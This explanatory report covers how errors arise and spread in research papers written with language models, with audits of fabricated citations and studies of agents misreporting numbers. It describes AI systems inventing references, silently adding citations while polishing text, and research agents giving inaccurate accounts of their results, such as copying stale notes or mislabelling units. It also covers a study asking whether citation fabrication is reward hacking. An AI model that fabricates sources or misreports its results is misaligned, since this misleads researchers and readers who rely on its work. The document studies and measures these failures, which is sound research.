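# Errors in research papers written with language models: how they arise, spread and get caught

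## How papers are drafted with language models, and which errors count

A language model (LLM) is a computer system trained to predict text, and it can write, summarise, code and answer questions. Researchers have used such models widely in scientific papers since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They use them to find earlier studies, analyse data and draft or polish prose. Some delegate the whole process to a research agent, a language model that can search the literature, run code and write the paper itself. Both practices introduce errors, such as a reference to a work that doesn't exist or a number taken from a different experiment. Papers also contained many errors before 2022, so an error count for recent papers is hard to interpret without a baseline error rate, which is how often the same error occurred before language models were widely used.

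### From polished sentences to whole papers

Much of the AI use that researchers report is for reading and editing. In a March 2026 Springer Nature survey with 10,480 responses, nearly half of respondents said they frequently used AI to gather information and to edit, according to the publisher's summary, *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026). OpenAI's usage figures for June and July 2026, cited in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026), are similar. Reading and learning made up more than 35% of scientific ChatGPT requests, writing more than 30%, and coming up with ideas about 7%. But the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2025) found that researchers use AI at every stage of their work, most commonly to test ideas, write code and draft papers.

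Surveys depend on what people admit to, so other researchers look for traces of language models in the text. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, searched about 1.2 million biomedical papers for 379 words that language models favour. For each word, they extended the trend from before ChatGPT to estimate the share of papers, h, that would contain it without language models, and compared h with the observed share, q. At most, every assisted paper contains the word, so the share of assisted papers is at least (q − h)/(1 − h). For the word "these" in abstracts from December 2025, q was 0.50 and h was 0.33, which gives a lower bound of 25%. Sets of many words give a tighter bound, which reached 89% for full papers. In passages of equal length, the estimate was 68% for Discussion sections and 32% for Methods sections.

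Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, estimate a lower share for astronomy, 54% in 2025, or up to 26 points higher under other assumptions about how the words would have spread without models. Neither method can distinguish a sentence polished by a model from a section written by one. Nearly all the astronomers who declared their use said it was for grammar, clarity or language editing, but fewer than 1% of the 2025 papers carried any declaration, and those who used models more heavily may well be less likely to declare it.

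Research agents automate the most steps in producing a paper. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, which proposes an idea, writes and runs the experiments, keeps notes, fills in a conference template section by section and then searches for works to cite. The team picked three of its papers and submitted them to a machine-learning workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as planned. They list the system's common failures, including wrong implementations of the main idea, duplicated figures and inaccurate citations.

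Newer agents do more of the research themselves. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, built mostly at Google, that adds a simulated peer reviewer whose objections trigger further experiments. The agent improved on the published method in 86 of 107 test papers. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) let an off-the-shelf coding agent choose its own question. All five runs, with no research input from people, ended in a revised paper whose results others can recompute.

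### Hand-offs and the four errors

The steps in producing a paper are much the same whether a person or a language model writes it. An analysis of sources and data produces numbers, which support the paper's claims, and citations link those claims to earlier work. The text then goes through review and publication, and later papers reuse it. At each hand-off from one step to the next, a person or a model copies, condenses or reinterprets the earlier material, and the next step often uses only that version. For example, The AI Scientist writes its papers from its own notes and plots, so an error in a note can end up in the draft even when the experiment's log is correct.

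*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) gives an example of an error that arises without any single blunder. An agent plans to add a component to an existing model, but when it writes the code, it uses the component as a replacement instead. The resulting score is real but supports a different comparison from the planned one. The paper calls an unresolved mismatch of this sort "claim drift". Hand-offs can also reduce accuracy by themselves. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) held the model, the stages and their prompts fixed and still measured losses of up to 40.5 accuracy points at the interfaces between stages.

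As a remedy, designers of research agents propose recording the provenance of each statement or number, meaning the source, data file or run that produced it. *ScientistOne* (2026) requires every claim to trace back to a grounding source through a recorded chain.

The rest of this report deals mainly with four errors, which a hypothetical paper can illustrate. The paper reports that a program for reading X-rays was right 81% of the time at hospital A and 74% at hospital B.

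- A fabricated citation is a reference to a work that does not exist. The paper credits its method to an article that no journal ever published.
- A miscitation is a reference to a real work that does not support the sentence citing it. The article exists, but it is about a different method.
- A wrong number has no correct result behind it, because someone mistyped it, a model made it up or faulty code produced it. A misattributed number is a real value reported for the wrong experiment, metric, run or statistic, such as 81% given as the result for hospital B.
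- An overclaim is a statement stronger or wider than the study's own evidence supports, such as "the program works in any hospital".

Fabricated citations, miscitations and overclaims call for different checks. A search of library databases will usually expose a fabricated citation. To find a miscitation, someone has to read the cited work. A paper can overclaim even when all its numbers and references are correct.

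### What propagation means

An error spreads within a paper when a later step builds on it. One wrong result file can put a wrong entry in a table, a wrong percentage in the abstract and a wrong claim in the conclusion. *The Hidden Methodological Layer* (2026), which catalogues threats to validity in software-engineering studies done with language models, has a category for this but records only three occurrences, perhaps because people seldom look for them. Such errors can be very hard to notice. In *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026), language models prepared survey data for analysis. The weakest model's scripts ran without warnings and produced variables that looked fine, and only a cell-by-cell comparison with the correct data revealed the mistakes. Data prepared by the best model gave the same coefficients as the correct data in all six follow-up regressions.

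An error spreads between papers when a later work repeats a wrong number, claim or reference from an earlier one. For example, a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, can copy a wrong figure from one of them.

Both differ from the propagation of uncertainty that science students learn. If a runner covers 100 ± 1 metres in 10 ± 0.1 seconds, each measurement has a relative uncertainty of 1%. The two uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 1.4%, so the speed is 10 ± 0.14 metres per second. This spread is known in advance and doesn't come from a mistake, whereas no error bar alerts the reader to a number from the wrong experiment.

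### A model of surviving errors

Take N items of one kind in a draft, say its reported numbers, and let p be the slip rate, the chance that any one of them is wrong. Check k might be a co-author's read-through or a script. It catches a share c_k of the errors that reach it and lets through the rest, 1 − c_k, which is its pass-through rate. The average number of errors left at the end is

E = N · p · ∏(1 − c_k)

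where ∏ means multiplying the pass-through rates of all the checks together.

A hypothetical paper has 200 numbers, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, so the draft contains two errors on average. A check that catches 50% of errors leaves one, and a second check that catches 20% of the remainder leaves 0.8. Each number then has a 0.4% chance of being wrong in print. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one in the published paper is 1 − 0.996^200, or about 55%.

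The average of 0.8 surviving errors is more reliable than the 55% chance of at least one, because it holds as long as each c_k describes the errors that reach that check. In practice, people tend to measure each check alone, on a fresh set of errors, and then multiply the results. If the 20% check finds only errors that the 50% check has already found, it adds nothing, so one error survives on average and the chance of at least one rises to about 63%. Two automated reviewers built on the same model could easily overlap like this.

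Slips also cluster. Suppose the 200 numbers come from 20 result files, ten from each, and the ten numbers from a bad file are all wrong and are caught or missed together. The average is still 0.8 errors per paper, but the chance that a paper has any errors falls to about 8%, and a paper with errors has about ten.

Catch rates also depend on the type of error. One obvious automated test checks whether a reported number appears anywhere in an agent's output files. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) found that this test accepts 87–95% of misattributed numbers, because those numbers are in the files. The catch rate c for misattributed numbers is therefore only 5–13%, however well the test catches invented ones.

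*meta-pipe* (2026), which describes an agent pipeline for systematic reviews, applies the same arithmetic to whole stages of work. Ten stages at 95% accuracy each would give only 60% accuracy from end to end if the stages were independent. The paper calls that figure much too pessimistic, since people correct some errors at set decision points and ordinary statistical code adds no language-model errors. It also argues that a misclassified study is simply absent and does no further damage, but this reason is weaker because a missing study can still shift the pooled result.

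### The human baseline

The largest count of reporting errors from before language models comes from psychology. Papers there usually report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (roughly, how much data went into it) and a p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect. A program can recalculate the p-value from the other two. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) used a tool called statcheck to do this for 30,717 articles from eight journals. Statcheck extracts results written in the field's standard format, recalculates each p-value, allows for rounding and flags mismatches. A mismatch counts as a gross inconsistency if the reported and recalculated p-values fall on opposite sides of 0.05, the usual threshold for significance.

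Of the 16,695 articles with readable results, 49.6% had at least one inconsistency and 12.9% had a gross one. Of the individual p-values, 9.7% were inconsistent and 1.4% grossly so. These rates are probably slightly too high. In a comparison with hand-checked articles, statcheck flagged 7.2% of p-values while human readers flagged 4.3%, mainly because statcheck counts "p = .000" as an error. It also read only about two thirds of the results.

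The figures show that errors can be far from independent. They average about 1.5 inconsistencies per article. If these were scattered at random over articles of equal length, nearly four in five articles would contain at least one, but only half did. Uneven article lengths explain part of the gap, and the rest suggests that errors cluster in particular papers.

Over the years, the error rate per p-value (p in the formula) held steady or fell. In two of the journals, the share of articles with at least one inconsistency still rose, because the number of test results per article (N) grew from about 10–15 to around 30.

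The GRIM test, which Brown and Heathers published in 2017, applies a similar idea to averages. If 25 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 5, their total is a whole number, so the mean must be a multiple of 0.04, and a reported mean of 3.47 is impossible. The test needs whole-number data and a small sample, and it gives misleading results for ages or composite scores. Like statcheck, it shows only that the reported figures cannot all be right. Finding out which one is wrong generally requires the raw data.

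For AI research itself there is a newer count. In December 2025 Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, ran a checker built on OpenAI's GPT-5 over 2,500 published papers from the conferences NeurIPS and ICLR and the journal TMLR. One model looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions between text and table, and another pass threw out false alarms. The checker flagged 4.7 mistakes per paper on average, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. Just over half concerned mathematics. The averages rose at all three venues:

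| Venue | Earliest papers | 2025 papers | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 3.8 (2021) | 5.9 | 55% |
| ICLR | 4.1 (2018) | 5.2 | 27% |
| TMLR | 5.0 (2022–23) | 5.5 | 10% |

The researchers who ran the study reviewed 316 flagged mistakes in 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. They judged that 86 of those might affect results or mislead a reader. They also planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If both rates held across the whole sample, the true average would be closer to 6.5 mistakes per paper than 4.7, though planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. The count is most useful as a baseline for wrong numbers and formulas, and of very little use for fabricated citations or overclaims.

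The evidence doesn't establish that language models caused the rise in mistakes per paper, although Holzwarth and colleagues' estimate of their use in full biomedical papers went from 19% in 2023 to 77% in 2025. The ICLR comparison starts in 2018, years before ChatGPT, and a first and a last value can't show when the increase happened. ICLR submissions grew from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 for 2026, which leaves reviewers less time for each paper. Papers also contain more material. Bianchi and colleagues still found a rise when they repeated the NeurIPS count on the first ten pages only, so longer appendices don't fully explain it. But ten pages can hold more equations and tables than they used to, and the study counts mistakes per paper, not per equation. It also doesn't give the checker's precision for each year, so some of the trend could be a change in false alarms. Language models may even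 have removed errors, since an author can run the checker for less than $0.50. Separating these explanations would require comparing assisted and unassisted papers from the same venue and year, and Bianchi and colleagues did not record which papers had help.

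## Fabricated citations

Fabricated citations are the easiest of the four errors to count, because a cited work either exists or doesn't. Two teams published large counts in May 2026. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated 146,932 new fabricated citations across four collections of papers for 2025 alone. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), a letter to The Lancet, found 4,046 in three years of biomedical papers. Both counts cover PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, where they differ by a factor of more than twenty. Much of the difference probably comes from which references each team checked.

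### Why models invent references

A language model writes a reference as it writes any other text, by adding one likely piece after another. References follow a rigid pattern of authors, year, title and journal, so a model can get the form right on any topic. The details depend on what the model retained from its training data. A famous paper appears in thousands of reference lists, so a model may reproduce its details exactly. For a rarely cited paper, it may retain only the topic and the names of some people who work on it. The most likely continuation is then a title that those people could have written. The model doesn't check the result against a library database unless it has a search tool and uses it.

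A model could also answer "I don't know", but training seems to discourage this. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, summarises an argument by Kalai and colleagues that standard training and testing reward a confident guess over an admission of ignorance. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct reference and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, so guessing is better than "I don't know" even at p = 0.01. If a wrong reference lost w points, the average score for a guess would be p − (1 − p)w, and guessing would be better only when p is above w/(1 + w), which is 50% when w = 1.

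Naboulsi put 900 questions to twelve versions of open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public. Some were base models, trained only to predict text. The others had also gone through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations raised fabrication sharply in the post-trained models but not in the base models, and the effect was 47.8 percentage points larger in the post-trained models. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

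It is less clear that the models invent references because training rewarded them for looking well sourced. Naboulsi predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most on the questions where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it didn't. A model that only follows the instruction to cite would produce much the same results. The models were also small by 2026 standards.

Training with search tools may be another cause of fabricated citations. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares open-weight models from 2025 with their 2026 successors, all running without internet access. The newer models cited far more, and the number of fabricated references per answer grew in all four pairs, even where the share of fabricated references did not. The paper conjectures that the newer models learned to cite while they had a search tool, and that without one they keep citing and make up what they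 would have looked up.

### How they get into a draft

The most obvious way for a fabricated citation to get into a paper is for an author to ask a model for sources and paste in the answer. In May 2026 the Journal of Medical Ethics retracted a paper by an American high-school student who had used AI to find and interpret sources without checking them, according to *谁的锅？*, a Chinese news report on such retractions (李 and 梅, 2026). But authors who never ask a model for sources can also end up citing invented ones.

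Maxim Topaz, who led the Lancet audit, regularly uses AI tools to polish his writing. After he submitted one paper, the journal's staff told him that a citation in it didn't lead to any source. This "deeply embarrassed" him and prompted the audit, he told MedPage Today in an interview that Awesome Capital (2026) reposted. Polishing is risky because a model typically rewrites the whole passage, including the citations, rather than correcting it in place as a spellchecker does, and it can change or add a citation in the process.

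A psychologist in San Francisco described the same problem to the blog Retraction Watch. She had collected her sources in a reference manager, but each time she used AI to refine the draft, it added references to works that don't exist. She deleted some and kept others to check later, in case they were real but hard to find. She said she then accidentally submitted the wrong version. A reference manager protects only the references that an author inserts with it, and a model adds its references as ordinary text.

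The clearest example involves formatting references. In September 2025, PNAS published a commentary on immune tissue in the ageing brain by two researchers at Israeli universities. It retracted the piece on 6 July 2026. 李 and 梅 report from the retraction notice that the editors had noticed citations they couldn't verify. The authors said they had used Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed identifiers into formatted references, and hadn't checked the results before submitting. The commentary listed a little over a dozen references, most of which match nothing in public databases. The authors had also used AI to make a figure, which broke a separate journal rule.

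A PubMed identifier is a serial number that the PubMed database gives to each article. It contains no information about the article's title or authors, so the only reliable way to identify the article is to look the number up, which a short script or a reference manager can do without error. A model working from memory has to recall which of tens of millions of articles the number belongs to. Copilot either didn't look the numbers up or didn't use what it found.

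Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, show how weak that memory is. They reversed the task, asking models for a title together with its identifier. One model gave the exact title of a real study of fat tissue and heart disease, but the PubMed identifier of an orthodontics paper.

If the PNAS authors' identifiers were correct, they started with real articles, and the citations became wrong in a single hand-off. That step required no judgement, which may be why nobody looked at the result. They could have checked it by searching for about a dozen titles.

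### Rates in laboratory tests

In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited did not exist. With GPT-4, the rate was 18%. In the experiments from 2023 to 2025 that Zhao and colleagues cite, fabrication rates ranged from 19.9% to 91.4%. The lowest rate comes from a test by Linardon and colleagues, in which GPT-4o invented 35 of 176 references on mental-health topics.

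These figures are now mainly of historical interest. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) sent Walters and Wilder's prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. These models rarely invented references, although some still do. Queen and Zou class the 2023 finding as expired, meaning that a fifth or less of the original effect remains.

Topaz and colleagues got much worse results from a harder test. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models, released between March 2023 and May 2026, to supply it in full without web search. A program then searched four databases for each title. The models invented a reference in 55.4% of the 24,518 responses. For the five models released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%. Ministral 3B, a very small model, had the highest rate, at 98.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest, at 10.2%,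 but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, it invented 21.3% of the references.

The two studies' results are compatible. A model writing a literature review can choose well-known works to cite, but a model filling a gap in a narrow passage can't. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was itself a fabricated citation from a published paper, so there was no original to recover and perhaps no well-known paper that fitted. Queen and Zou's panel also includes newer models. Someone who asks a 2026 model for the main papers on a topic will mostly get real ones, but the risk of a fabricated citation is much higher if they ask it to source a specific sentence from memory.

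Models also made mistakes when citing real papers. When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, the journal was right 97.1% of the time, but the full author list was right only 51.7% of the time. When the list was wrong, the first author was usually correct and the model had made up the co-authors. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of getting every field right, at only 54.6% of its responses.

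Fabrication rates measured in the laboratory can't be applied directly to published papers, because authors write many references without a model, use models that can search, and catch some of the fabricated citations. Researchers have to check published reference lists to find out how many remain.

### Counting the excess of unmatched references

Zhao and colleagues collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv (mostly preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (preprints in biology), SSRN (working papers in social science, law and the humanities) and a random 10% of PubMed Central articles since 2020.

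A program searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large databases of academic work, and accepted near matches. This found 95.1% of the references. GPT-4o-mini then discarded references to non-academic items and repaired titles that the software had extracted badly, and a second search left 1.54% unmatched. The team looked up the rest in Google Scholar and accepted a reference if it had a clear match there or if several papers consistently cited a work with that title.

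Many of the references that remained unmatched are real, because formatting damage can make a title unrecognisable and no database covers everything. The unmatched share was fairly stable up to late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treat that level as their baseline error rate, b. If u is the unmatched share in a later month, the estimated share of fabricated references is u − b. They estimate this excess with a regression, and the method never identifies a particular reference as fake. In a hypothetical month with u = 0.8% and b = 0.5%, 0.3% of references would be fabricated, and an unmatched reference would have a 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%, chance of being one of them.

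The excess grew in all four collections, most steeply from mid-2024, and by August 2025 it had reached these levels:

| Collection | Estimated fabricated share of references | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate of 146,932 for 2025 assumes that the trends continued to the end of the year. PubMed Central has a low rate but contributes most of the total because it is so large.

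Zhao and colleagues call their estimate conservative, and in two respects it clearly is. A real title with invented authors counts as a match, and so does a fabricated work that several papers have already cited. The estimate could still be too high, mainly because it assumes that b stays constant. If the databases became slightly worse at covering new publications after 2022, the calculation would count the missing works as fabrications. A change in b of only 0.1 percentage points would account for more than a third of the PubMed Central figure.

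Drift alone would not easily explain where the excess appears, though. Zhao and colleagues estimated language-model use from the wording of arXiv abstracts and found more fabricated references in subfields with higher estimated use. The correlation was 0.44, so differences in estimated use are associated with about a fifth of the variation between subfields. Individual papers showed the same pattern.

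Most affected papers contain few fabricated references. In PubMed Central, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 1.43 percentage points, while the share with half or more unmatched rose by 0.018 points. On arXiv, the increases were 3.6 and 0.1 points. SSRN is a partial exception, since the share of papers with mostly unmatched references rose by 2 points there. A reviewer who checks only a few references will therefore usually find nothing wrong, and most fabricated references pass arXiv's moderation and journals' peer review.

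Zhao and colleagues also compared people who cite fabricated works with people who wrote similar papers in the same field at around the same time. They can't tell which unmatched references are fake, so they weight each one by its probability of being fabricated. Before 2023, last authors on affected papers had published about 62% fewer papers than their counterparts on arXiv and bioRxiv, 73% fewer on SSRN and 27% fewer in PubMed Central. Single authors and small teams had higher rates of fabricated citations than large teams, perhaps because fewer people read the reference list.

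By 2025 the gap in output had largely closed. On arXiv, authors who cite fabricated works had increased their output 1.9 times as much as the comparison group. Zhao and colleagues think this suggests that language models help less experienced researchers publish more, including more inaccurate work. Some of the larger increase could be a selection effect, because an author who writes many papers in 2025 has more chances to be caught with a fabricated reference.

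The names in fabricated references were 22.2% less likely than usual to match any real researcher. When they did match, the researcher had on average 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than researchers credited in comparable real references, and more often had a male name. This is roughly what one would expect if models fill the author field with names that appear often in their training data. The real references in affected papers also leaned towards prominent authors, which may well matter more because there are many more real references than fabricated ones.

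### Checking references against their identifiers

Topaz and colleagues looked for individual fabrications in the 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central's Open Access subset from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. Of the 125.6 million references in these papers, they kept the 97.1 million (77%) that had a PubMed identifier.

For each of these, a program fetched the identifier's record and compared it with the reference as printed in the citing paper. It flagged mismatches and removed those that looked like extraction faults. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, then screened out formatting differences, such as an informally shortened title. The program searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. If a title appeared in any of them, the reference was real but had the wrong identifier. The team classed the rest as fabricated.

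This procedure found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one in 2023. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026, up to 18 February. Three reviewers checked 500 entries without knowing how the system had classified them. Its precision was 91%, so perhaps 3,700 of the 4,046 are true fabrications. The check did not measure recall, the share of all fabrications that the system finds.

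CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports further results from the letter. About 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, and the rate of fabricated references was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers. But one 2025 paper on a bladder surgery technique had 18 fabricated references out of 30, all of which fitted the narrow topic and named real urologists.

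In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews, considered the results serious but said the letter lacks considerable detail about its methods. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, objected that the letter treats all references alike, whether or not a paper's conclusions depend on them. Zhao and colleagues' estimate has the same limitation.

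### Why the two counts differ

Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 fabricated references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz and colleagues found in just over three years. The size of the archive doesn't explain the difference, because Zhao and colleagues' data, scaled up from the one-tenth sample, contain about 55,000 papers a month, compared with about 66,000 for Topaz and colleagues.

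Growth over time also explains little of the gap. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers for the last quarter of 2025, or about 340 a month. Zhao and colleagues' figure for August is 24 times as high. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference shows a gap too. It rose by 2 percentage points or more in each of Zhao and colleagues' collections, whereas Topaz and colleagues' figure of one paper in 458 is only 0.2%.

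The audit may well have missed fabricated references because it checked only those with a PubMed identifier, which a nonexistent work doesn't have. One reader argued in a comment under Retraction Watch's report that authors seldom type these numbers in, and that publishers or PubMed Central mostly add them by matching references against the database. If so, a fabricated reference would usually match nothing, get no number and never be checked. Topaz and colleagues could then detect only the fabrications that came with a made-up identifier or that the software had matched to the wrong record.

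The audit excluded 28.5 million references, or about 760,000 a month. For this explanation to close the gap, about 7,800 of those a month, or 1 in 100, would have to be fabricated. Among references with an identifier, the fabrication rate in late 2025 was about 1 in 7,600. A difference that large is plausible because whether a reference has an identifier is closely related to whether the work exists.

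The restriction could therefore account for the whole gap, though the arithmetic doesn't prove that it does. Topaz and colleagues describe the excluded references as mostly websites, books and reports, many of which Zhao and colleagues' method would have discarded as non-academic. If only a quarter of the excluded references are academic, about 4% of that quarter would have to be fabricated, which is high but perhaps not impossible for the group where fabrications are concentrated. A direct test would be to draw 1,000 references without an identifier from 2025 papers and search for each by hand. If the restriction explains the whole gap, about ten should be impossible to find. Zhao and colleagues' matching could also be rerun only on references with an identifier, where the excess should then almost vanish.

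Two other differences may contribute. Topaz and colleagues applied several filters to avoid false accusations, and each may have discarded some fabricated citations. Zhao and colleagues' excess may include real works missing from their databases.

A hand-checked count from another field suggests how large that second problem could be. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all 17,842 papers from three leading computational linguistics conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, in 2024 and 2025. They compared the titles of references that mention arXiv or one of these conferences with titles in several databases. The similarity of two titles was 1 − d/L, where d is the number of single-character changes that turn one into the other and L is the length of the longer title. They treated a reference as a possible fabrication if the similarity was below 0.9, which means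 more than six changes for a 60-character title. They then searched for these references by hand and stopped at the first confirmed fabrication in each paper.

Fabricated citations appeared in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. The share of papers affected rose from 0.28% to 2.59% between those years, and was 3.7% at EMNLP 2025, the latest conference. Nine in ten papers that cited an unmatched title contained no fabrication, so a single unmatched title is very weak evidence against a paper. Four or more unmatched titles are much stronger evidence, since 77% of papers with that many contained a fabrication.

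Candidates made up 0.44% of all references in 2024 and 0.63% in 2025. Applying Zhao and colleagues' method to these numbers, with 2024 as the baseline, gives an excess of about 840 references. The hand check confirmed at least one fabrication in each of 275 papers from 2025, and those papers contain roughly 800 candidates in total. The true number of fabrications among the candidates is therefore between 275 and 800, so the excess is about 1.05 to 3 times the true number.

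PubMed Central's references are more varied and probably harder to match, so the overestimate there could be larger. But even dividing the estimate by three would leave about 2,700 fabrications a month, eight times what Topaz and colleagues found. The Lancet count is best treated as a minimum, because it shows a steep rise in one detectable kind of fabrication and probably misses most of the others. Zhao and colleagues' figure is the better guide to the total, though the true number may be a few times higher or lower.

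### What caused the rise

All three audits found a steep rise in fabricated citations after language models came into use, and Zhao and colleagues found more fabrications where the writing showed more signs of model use. Together with the laboratory results, this makes language models the most likely main cause. But none of the audits observed anyone using a model, and non-existent references could have several other causes.

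Fabricated references are older than ChatGPT. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, discusses one with 43 citations in Google Scholar and argues that a language model need not have invented it, though many people would assume one had. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it finds only in other papers' reference lists, so a mistake can look like a real publication. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a 2024 conference paper that never existed. They warn against treating a fabricated reference as proof of AI use, because an author could have copied it from such an entry by hand.

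Paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, are another possible source. CIDRAP reports that the Lancet team found 11 papers in one surgical journal that shared two core authors and contained 15 fabricated references in total. Their subjects were as far apart as gene editing and gut bacteria. The team also names changes in journal indexing as a possible factor. Subtracting a baseline removes the effect of these causes only if it stayed constant, and paper mills may have grown since 2022. Paper mills may also use language models, in which case the two explanations overlap.

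It is unclear why the steep rise began in mid-2024, when ChatGPT had been available since late 2022. Topaz and colleagues point to the 100 to 200 days between submission and publication, which could explain some of the delay in journals. But arXiv posts most preprints within days, and fabricated citations rose there at the same time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise was caused by the arrival of AI search and research assistants, which supply citations as part of an answer. That is plausible, but search tools should also make references more accurate. This explanation would fit better if many people were using models that had learned to cite but weren't searching, as *ResearchMath-14K* conjectures for its own results.

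The cause is even harder to establish for a single published reference. For 50 of their test passages, Topaz and colleagues gave models text that had carried a fabricated reference in print. The models often invented a reference again, but almost never the same one. Identifiers overlapped in 0.1% of cases, and the titles bore little resemblance to the published ones. Running a suspicious passage through a model therefore can't show whether a model wrote the original reference. An audit also can't show whether an invented reference came in through a search, a round of polishing or a formatting step. In the PNAS case, this is known from the authors' admission.

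## Numbers that do not match the results

A database search exposes most fabricated citations, but showing that a number is wrong usually requires the data behind it, and few published papers come with all their data. Research agents' working folders normally contain the scripts, logs and result files, so most of the evidence on wrong and misattributed numbers comes from papers that agents wrote alone. The measured rates range from less than 1% of numbers to about 30%, largely because the studies count different things.

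### From result file to sentence

Models often do more than copy a number from a file into a sentence. They choose a result, calculate a difference or a percentage from it, round the answer, add a unit and describe what it measures. An error at any of these steps can produce a number that looks as plausible as the correct one. Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, had agents revise papers, and members of the team then recomputed some of the numbers by hand from the raw results. These are some of the errors they found:

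| Type of slip | Printed | Data give | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | −3.0% | −3.05% | The agent rounded towards zero |
| Rounding | +15.1 | 15.04 | The agent rounded up instead of down |
| Wrong unit | 48 points | 24 points | The agent wrote a count of 48 episodes out of 200 as percentage points |
| Wrong denominator | 19.6% | 19.7% | The correct rate is 88 out of 446 items, but there was also a similar count of 438 |
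| Wrong set of runs | +6.8 | 5.9 | The agent calculated a reduction over different runs |
| Miscount | 53.6% | 54.0% | The agent miscounted one model's readable records |
| Neighbouring quantity | 14 series | 12 series | The agent counted two variants as separate series |

The wrong unit is the most serious of these errors, because it doubles the size of an effect. It is also easy to miss, because a co-author who looks up the number 48 will find it in the data. The other errors are smaller, and most would not change a conclusion. But a rate taken over the wrong set of runs is only close to the correct rate if the two sets give similar results, and in another paper they might not.

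Some rounding errors come from rounding before subtracting. Suppose two accuracies are 84.46% and 69.34%. The difference is 15.12 points, which rounds to 15.1. An agent that subtracts the rounded values in a table, 84.5 and 69.3, gets 15.2. Rounding to one decimal place first can shift a difference by up to 0.1 points, which matters little for a gain of 15 points but a lot for a gain of 0.2.

Out-of-date notes are another source of error. Research folders often contain text files that record the main results. If someone later reruns an experiment, the result file changes but the note may not. Nguyen and Bagci found agents copying values from such notes even though the raw data contradicted them. One of the two team members who recomputed the numbers made the same mistake, accepting three wrong ones because a written log of results supported them.

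### How often agents get a number wrong in revision

Nguyen and Bagci took ten public repositories containing the code and raw results of recent research and removed the papers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote a new draft for each repository. Sonnet or the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 then revised the drafts, half the time to satisfy an LLM reviewer, a language model asked to score the paper. The models had added or changed 1,192 numbers in the 40 revised drafts, and Nguyen and Bagci sampled 300 of these at random.

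Two models, Sonnet and the larger Claude Opus 5.5, each checked all 300 numbers against the raw data. Neither could see how the writing agent had arrived at a number or use written notes as evidence. They gave the same verdict on 90% of the numbers. Both found errors in the same 13, which gives the estimate of about 4%. They disagreed about whether another nine were wrong, and if all nine are, the rate is about 7%.

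The estimate is rough because it rests on only 13 errors. Sampling error alone allows a true rate of about 2.5% to 7%. The estimate also depends on which numbers are counted. At least one auditor classed 85 of the 300 numbers as a setting, a convention or otherwise not a claim. Excluding those raises the rate to 6% (13 of 215) and the upper end of that range to 10%.

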